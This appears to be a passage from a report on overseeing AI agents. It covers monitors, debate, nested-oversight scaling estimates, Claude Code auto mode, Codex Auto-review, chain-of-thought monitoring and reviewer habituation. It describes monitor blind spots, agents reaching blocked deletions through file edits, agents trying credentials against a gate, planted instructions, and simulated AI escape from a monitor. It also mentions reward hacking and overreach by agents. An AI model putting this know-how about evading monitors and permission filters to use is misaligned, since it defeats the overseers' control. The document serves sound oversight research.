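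Adjusting the monitor is hard because people review only the actions it flagged. The company learns a lot about false alarms but almost nothing about misses, so retraining on these verdicts alone will tend to make the monitor flag fewer actions, whether or not it should. The verdicts may also be unreliable if the manager approves requests out of habit.

### When checking is easier than doing

Scalable oversight relies largely on the idea that checking work can be easier than doing it. For example, a manager who cannot write billing code can still test it by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking that the balance is unchanged. If checking is easier for enough kinds of work, a person or a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger AI system.

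But she has to know what to check, and many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did not. Checking is also difficult when the evidence is elsewhere, as the backup schedule for "exports_old" may be.

AI reviewers can also miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, and all seven involved information deleted from a paper. Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong number because the reviewer has to know that it should be there. Likewise, if an agent deletes a folder without backing it up first, no line in its log will look suspicious.

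An AI system can make checking easier by writing a critique, a list of possible flaws for a person to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes early experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024. Critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code that models had written, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to critique.

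*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who have not responded to a claim. Reviewers must still check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it and worked 24 to 34 per cent faster. This task suits machine help unusually well because the law specifies what to check and the assistant can cite the document relevant to each item, whereas a manager reading an agent's log has no such list.

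### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018. Each debater is meant to expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of early debate experiments as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. But in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently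 beat letting the judge answer directly. Part of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

In more recent studies, human judges assessed questions on which they already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and found that debate raised accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of a strong model, and picked again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, but consultancy did not improve it.

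That is a real gain from a low starting point, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended up with the right answer. Guessing would have produced about 46 right answers, and the difference between 53 and 46 could easily be chance. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. A security team would want much higher reliability before letting a debate decide whether an agent may delete the invoices.

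AI judges gained less consistently. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation. They had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges did less checking of their own after seeing the critic's response.

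Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests running a small trial before relying on a critic. They also found no measurable benefit from adding rebuttals, so a single independent critique gave most of the improvement.

Developers can also use debate during training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the first evidence that this training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. If it works, there would be fewer harmful actions to catch. But in other work they cite, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit its mistakes.

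### When the overseen system outgrows its overseer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it.

Engels and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G in a game and the overseen system has E_H, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)). The probability is one half at equal ratings and 1 in 11 when the overseer is rated 400 points lower. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For each game, they fitted lines relating general rating to skill, one for overseers and one for overseen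 systems. These lines matter because a 400-point difference in general rating can correspond to much more or much less than 400 points in a particular game.

They then calculated the probability that "nested" oversight succeeds. In this setup, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. The table gives the estimated probability of success with the best number of steps when the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer.

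| Game | Overseer | Overseen system | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers who vote to expel a suspect | One hidden Mafia member | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge | Two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A code reviewer | A programmer who hides a fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor at a fictional AI company | An AI that tries to escape | 9.4% |

The success rate in Debate, 51.7 per cent, is barely above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It is far higher than the rates in the other games, where random players almost never win. For still stronger systems, success rates fall further or, in Debate, level off near 50 per cent.

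One encouraging result from Engels and colleagues is that overseers in Debate and Wargames improved with general ability, while the systems they oversaw gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, the overseen systems gained more, mainly because stronger models produced more working backdoors, though these were no better hidden.

The games are simple, and the models, such as GPT-4o, cheated because the researchers told them to. The nested results were calculated, because the experiments tested only single steps. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any actual monitor, but the direction is plausible, and it matters in practice because a company that buys more capable agents every few months and keeps its old monitor is widening the capability gap between them.

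### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and describes a new mode where an AI filter approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97 per cent by August.

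A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99 per cent. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 per cent of single requests. This may mean that they review single requests less carefully, although people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

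Auto mode allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading or searching files. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because the user can review and undo them in the version history. Nearly everything else goes to the filter. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the filter. It also removes the material the agent has read, which may contain planted instructions.

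When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If these rates applied to the 200-agent company, the first stage alone would flag 340 harmless actions an hour and miss a harmful one about every 38 hours. Both stages together would flag 16 harmless actions an hour and miss a harmful one about every 15 hours. At 10 minutes per flag, investigating them all would take 57 people with the first stage alone and three with both, a reduction that could lead a company to accept the extra misses. The 17 per cent is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be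 anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The user knows what she meant, so in principle she is the best person to catch such errors.

Anthropic's next test suggests that human reviewers often don't refuse dangerous commands. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while the filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier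 requests. This decline is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Yan's 18 requests were too few to show.

Yan's participants stopped 60 per cent of overreach when they approved every action, more than four times the testers' rate. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday errands, while the testers read commands in a test project that wasn't theirs, with nothing of their own at stake. Either difference could explain much of the gap. Anthropic also sells the filter that performed better, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable, ideally with developers working on their own code.

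Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier account, Anthropic acknowledged that the filter is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

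### An independent test, and OpenAI's reviewer agent

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or the risk is not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0 per cent of the harmful ones went through, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent.

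Part of the gap comes from actions the filter never saw. Of the 253 actions, 36.8 per cent were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode lets through. An agent that couldn't delete something with the usual command often got the same result by editing a file. The share of misses was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9 per cent. Even among the 160 actions the filter did judge, it missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

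Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to their deliberate choice of ambiguous cases. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), another test of decisions about agents' actions, adds that blocking some of the harmless actions may not have been an error, since stopping to ask can be the right response to an unclear instruction. Anthropic has also changed the filter since Ji and colleagues' test appeared in April. Their test doesn't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it contains vague instructions of the same sort as a request to free up space on a shared drive, so the 17 per cent figure offers little reassurance to an office manager who makes such a request.

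OpenAI uses a similar design in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and has to ask before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review switched on, a second agent answers these requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

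In synthetic tests, the reviewer agent refused 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of those that resulted from certain kinds of planted instruction. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0 per cent of attempts when Codex had full access, but in 5.8 per cent with Auto-review, a mode that uses both a reviewer agent and the sandbox. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. That result is little evidence of how well Anthropic's filter works, because the company's latest models also resisted more than 99.9 per cent of attempts with permission checks off.

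Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer agent does not guarantee security. It judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't check what an agent does inside. They also don't regard it as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may find cause for concern that the action alone does not reveal. For example, the line "The user only mentioned her own files, but I'll clear the shared ones too" would show overreach before the deletion begins. An action filter such as Anthropic's checks the command and not the reasoning, so each method can catch cases that the other misses.

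Reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the monitoring was less dependable for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from adversarial tests, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers as an extra safeguard, and says the results show a need for ways to audit a model that don't depend on its reasoning.

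Some outside experts worried more about future models, according to Fortune (2026). They feared that one of Astra's design features, looped Transformers, would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. For a company that uses agents, the immediate consequence is that changing the model can weaken a monitor even if the monitor itself hasn't changed, so the company needs to retest the monitor after every model upgrade.

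### Shared blind spots

A common objection to all these designs, which Ghanem and Al-Bander raise about audits, is that the checker may share the faults of what it checks, and comparisons of models support this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If monitors' misses were correlated that strongly, any number of monitors would be worth at most about 1.4 independent ones. This estimate probably overstates the problem, since an unexpected event makes all forecasts less accurate, whatever methods produced them.

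Using different models as checkers seems to help when the task is finding errors. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar test, also with errors planted in papers, in which the best model caught 71.6 per cent and all the models combined caught 83.3 per cent. But pooling also adds up the false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Three monitors that each wrongly flag a different 0.4 per cent of harmless actions would send the 200-agent company 48 false alarms an hour, instead of the 16 from one monitor.

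Another reply is to have people audit a random sample of the actions that no monitor flagged. People and AI reviewers notice different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, humans wrote 80 per cent of the comments about a paper's novelty or overall argument, while AI reviewers concentrated on details. After a trial of AI-written reviews at a large AI conference, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed the people who ran the reviewing. Of those surveyed, 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

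Those reviewers had time to think, however. People who click through requests catch much less of what a filter misses. By Anthropic's published counts, its testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the filter blocked (15 per cent), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5 per cent). Adding the testers to the filter would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The commands that the filter missed were apparently harder for people too, so an auditor of unflagged actions needs more time per action than an approver usually takes. Even then, a sample of practical size will reveal common blind spots but not rare ones.

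Fixed rules also avoid the objection, because they don't rely on judgement that the checker and agent might share. If the agent's account has no permission to delete folders, the agent can't delete one, however harmless the deletion looks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written instructions for coding agents with a gate that automatically refuses forbidden requests. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, none did, although it had to refuse requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried seven times, using every credential it could find, and then reported that the gate had stopped it.

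But fixed rules miss problems they don't cover. Auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project is itself a fixed rule, and it accounts for many of the misses in AmPermBench. Rules that apply to one action at a time also can't detect a problem that appears only across several. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) shows this with an agent that reads information, combines it and proposes a meeting time. In two versions of the task, the permission check allowed all three steps, yet the agent proposed a different time in each. The cause could have been a harmless way of breaking a tie or a planted instruction, and checking each action separately could not distinguish between them.

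The network policy in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* combines the two approaches. Fixed rules allow expected destinations and block unwanted ones, and only unfamiliar destinations need approval.

### What people still have to do

None of these designs removes people altogether, but they move much of the work to before and after the agent acts.

| Design | Before the agents run | While they run | Afterwards |
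|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a human queue | Set the thresholds | Judge flagged actions | Read a sample of unflagged actions |
| Critique or debate | Test whether the critic beats the judge | Verify the critic's claims and decide | Find out which decisions were wrong |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Say which places are trusted and what to block | Take over after repeated blocks | Review file edits inside the project |
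| Codex with Auto-review | Set the limits of the sandbox | Answer when the agent finds no safer way | Review what happened inside the sandbox |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Test the monitor on each new model | Investigate flags | Compare the reasoning with the actions |
| Fixed rules | Write the rules | Decide on exceptions | Look for gaps |

The work of reviewing actions while agents run shrinks the most. If the 200-agent company's 4,000 consequential actions an hour reached people at the same rate as OpenAI's 720, people would receive about 17 requests an hour. One reviewer could then spend three minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. With 2,000 agents, people would receive 167 requests an hour, which would take more than eight reviewers at three minutes each.

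The number of harmful actions the monitor misses also grows in proportion to the number of agents, but reviewers don't see these actions in their queues. If 200 agents take about ten harmful actions a day, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of them would miss about one a day. With 2,000 agents, it would miss about ten. Someone still has to find the missed actions in the record and repair the damage.

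## Usage records from deployed coding agents

Companies that supply or use coding agents log ordinary work, outside any experiment, over many months. The logs record what people did, such as approving a command, interrupting the agent or commenting on its code, but rarely whether the agent's action was harmful. They are therefore good evidence of how much people review but weak evidence of how much harm reviewers catch.

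### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by the number of sessions they have completed. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when the default settings still required approval of every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20 per cent of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

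Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic infers that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but about 91 per cent of turns still ran without interruption.

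Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user had already received enough help. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, users correct or inform Claude in about 1.6 per cent of turns when they are new and 2.9 per cent when they are experienced. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

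The study also plots auto-approval and interruption separately against experience. These curves can't show that the people who turn on auto-approve are the ones who watch closely. Some experienced users might approve every step and interrupt often, while others turn on auto-approve and leave the agent unattended. Comparing interruptions in auto-approved and manually approved sessions would test Anthropic's interpretation more directly.

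The curves may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between signing up and the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. People who had a bad experience with an agent may have left long before reaching that total, so the most experienced group could contain an unusually large share of people who trust agents.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decline as a sign that users get better results with less intervention, and the rise in interventions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations are plausible, so the intervention rate can't measure the quality of oversight by itself. It depends on how often the agent needs correcting as well as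 how closely people watch.

The median turn also lasted only about 45 seconds, which leaves a user little time to notice a problem and stop it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Users have more time to interrupt these turns, but many more steps to follow.

Claude also stops to ask for clarification. It does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. Its questions help people direct their attention, but only to problems the agent has recognised, so an agent that wrongly believes "exports_old" is a duplicate has no reason to ask before deleting it.

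### Safeguards and irreversible actions

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

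Claude produced these estimates by reading each call together with the instructions and conversation that preceded it. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the customer data, so they validated the method on internal data that they could inspect. When Claude classified a call as having no human involvement, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. However, some customers may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

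Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, where errors are harder to see. Claude found it in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

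The 0.8 per cent figure supports reserving human approval for irreversible actions. At that rate, the 200-agent company's 4,000 actions an hour would produce 32 requests, which one reviewer could read in 16 minutes, compared with 200 requests at the 5 per cent assumed earlier. But the company's irreversible share would probably be higher than 0.8 per cent, because its 4,000 actions are all consequential, while Anthropic's sample includes calls that only retrieve information. Claude also had to judge reversibility from the surrounding text, which may not show that a backup has expired.

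Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a person can run the result, compare versions and undo a change before releasing it. Anthropic warns that agents may be harder to supervise in fields where people can't check work in these ways. It also thinks many of the riskiest-looking calls were security evaluations rather than real operations, so the sample gives only a rough idea of how much dangerous work agents do.

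### Reviewers of agents' code on GitHub

Pull requests are better evidence of whether individual reviewers change, because their records link each review to a named account and a piece of code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by AI agents. The 11,429 reviews came from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and covered about seven months of 2025.

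Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided the pooled reviews into ten groups by experience.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

GitHub lets reviewers comment without approving or rejecting the code, and most reviews in the first tenth were comments of this kind. The low approval rates therefore don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code.

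The table compares the lowest and highest levels of experience, which makes the change look large. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record in half by date, approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The trend is too consistent to be chance, but only 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, while 28 per cent became less so and the rest didn't change.

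Several checks address other explanations for the rise:

- **Calendar time.** Approval might have risen for everyone over the year. In separate models for 343 reviewers, the number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did. But both numbers increase together for any one reviewer, so the models can separate them only through variation in how fast people review.
- **Easier work.** The median size of pull requests stayed about the same. A change of the same length can still be simpler or better written, however.
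- **General leniency.** Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of people's. By June, approval of people's code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, about 10 points below that of agents' code.
- **One improving agent.** People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Few reviewers had enough reviews of more than one agent for a firm conclusion.

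The comparison with human code is the best evidence that reviewers did not simply become more lenient. But it can't rule out that the agents improved, because better agents would produce the same pattern. Similar shifts across agents don't rule this out either, since the developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if quality improved.

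Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments declined. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely.

Rising approval and falling comments are weaker evidence of less careful review than they seem, because the number of comments doesn't show how much a reviewer read. Someone who carefully reads good code will also approve more and comment less, because she finds fewer problems. A decline in comments on code that independent testers knew to be faulty would be stronger evidence.

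The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This doesn't measure how thorough the reviews were, because a request may wait all day and then be read in two minutes. Longer waits suggest that reviewers were busier, and the queueing models show how a busy reviewer may sensibly skip checks she would otherwise make.

The results also vary by agent. Approval of Copilot's code rose by 9.1 points among its 241 repeat reviewers. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller or slightly negative, and none was clearly different from zero, so most of the evidence for a general effect comes from Copilot.

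### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what happens to review when an organisation deliberately increases the volume of code. In June 2025, the technology chief of an unnamed mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and the activity of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

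The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the number of reviewers did not increase as quickly. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
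| Developers who reviewed | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by people without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Automated review overtook human review shortly after the company announced the target. The share of pull requests that people approved silently stayed at about half, but the total number of pull requests had tripled. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before and still commented on only about three reviews a month. People therefore commented on a smaller share of pull requests, but they did not necessarily read less, because a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

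Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 1.7 times as many if the percentages and totals share a baseline. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. Coverage fell despite the increase in human effort, as expected when review capacity is limited.

Some of the fall came from a company policy, introduced late in the study, of sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Pull requests that still received a written human comment did not move faster. The slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours from first commit to merging or closing in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around careful human review.

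This differs from the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspect. A manager who decides that people need not read certain changes lowers coverage deliberately and can see by how much, whereas a reviewer who stops paying attention lowers the detection rate without anyone knowing. The remedy for low coverage is a better rule for choosing what people read, while inattention calls for different working conditions.

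He and colleagues found little sign that reviewers neglected AI-authored code in particular. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review, got about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging or closing. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell across the company, but at any given time reviewers seem to have been slightly more attentive to AI-authored code.

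### Why a flat revert rate is only weak reassurance

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because someone found a problem with it. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and it did not increase among developers who adopted AI tools. Developers opened more bug fixes than usual in the one or two weeks after merging AI-authored code, but the number of new features rose by about as much, so the increase was not specific to repairs.

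He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If reviewers had been catching many obvious failures in early 2025 and then stopped, someone would probably have had to undo more changes.

These measures miss several kinds of damage. Many defects never lead to a revert, because a programmer fixes them in a new change or nobody finds them. Code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. He and colleagues had no incident records, so a change that leaked customer data would count as one revert at most. The company may also have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes, which would make AI-authored code look better than it is.

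Staff also have to notice a faulty change before they can revert it, so a company whose staff understand less of its code might revert fewer faulty changes.

Even if quality did hold up, the records don't show why. People may have skipped the changes that were least likely to contain faults. The AI reviewers may have caught what people missed, or human review may never have prevented many reverts. The number of reviewers the company needs depends on which explanation is right, but the data can't distinguish between them because the company introduced automated review so broadly.

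### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* dates the increase from autumn 2025 to spring 2026 and describes meta-work as setting up, directing and supervising AI systems. The 22 per cent is therefore a share of sessions, not working time, and includes writing instructions as well as checking results.

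Agents spent about 80 per cent of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Anthropic calls human attention the bottleneck, and one employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". By August, agents worked about six hours for every hour people worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that even non-technical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

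Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting can even help security, since an agent isn't doing any damage while it waits for an answer. The risk is that managers who treat the waiting as waste will be tempted to remove the questions that cause it.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, September 2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A screening system checked every action before it ran, more than a billion in the month, and blocked about 1 in 47,000, or over 21,000. If people spent 10 minutes investigating each blocked action, the work would occupy about 22 full-time employees.

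Like a high approval rate, the low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the screening system misses many of their harmful attempts.

All these figures come from a company that sells the agents and has an interest in showing that they do a lot of work and that it supervises them well. They also describe an AI developer whose staff are unusually committed to using its product. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data to monitor such figures, which would make future figures more credible.

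### Learned trust or declining scrutiny

These records have two main interpretations. The optimistic one is that reviewers learn what an agent does well, stop reading the routine parts and save their attention for the risky ones. The pessimistic one is that repeated good results make reviewers stop looking, so they would miss a serious fault. Anthropic leans towards the first for its experienced users, while Yu and colleagues lean towards the second for reviewers on GitHub.

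Approval rates can't distinguish between them. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 pull requests, 40 of which are defective, and sends back only those in which she finds a defect.

| | Defective | Share she detects | Sent back | Defective but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 90% | 36 | 4 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Later, if she has stopped looking | 40 | 45% | 18 | 22 |

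In both later cases, her approval rate rises from 64 to 82 per cent and she writes fewer comments. This could mean that she has stopped objecting to harmless code written in an unfamiliar style, which would be an improvement. It could also mean that she has stopped looking at the changes, in which case she approves eleven times as many defective ones.

People can reasonably trust an agent to avoid common faults and still have little basis for trusting it to avoid rare ones. The median reviewer in the GitHub study did 17 reviews. Even if she knew that all 17 pull requests were flawless, the true defect rate could be as high as 16 per cent. A Claude Code user who has seen no harm in 750 sessions can rule out a rate above about 1 session in 250, assuming that she would have noticed any harm. That record is good evidence that the agent is useful, but it is not enough to judge the risk of much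 rarer disasters.

An agent's good record is also weak evidence about attacks. Knowing where faults usually occur helps reviewers most when the causes stay the same, but an attacker can plant an instruction that affects the kind of code reviewers have learned to skip.

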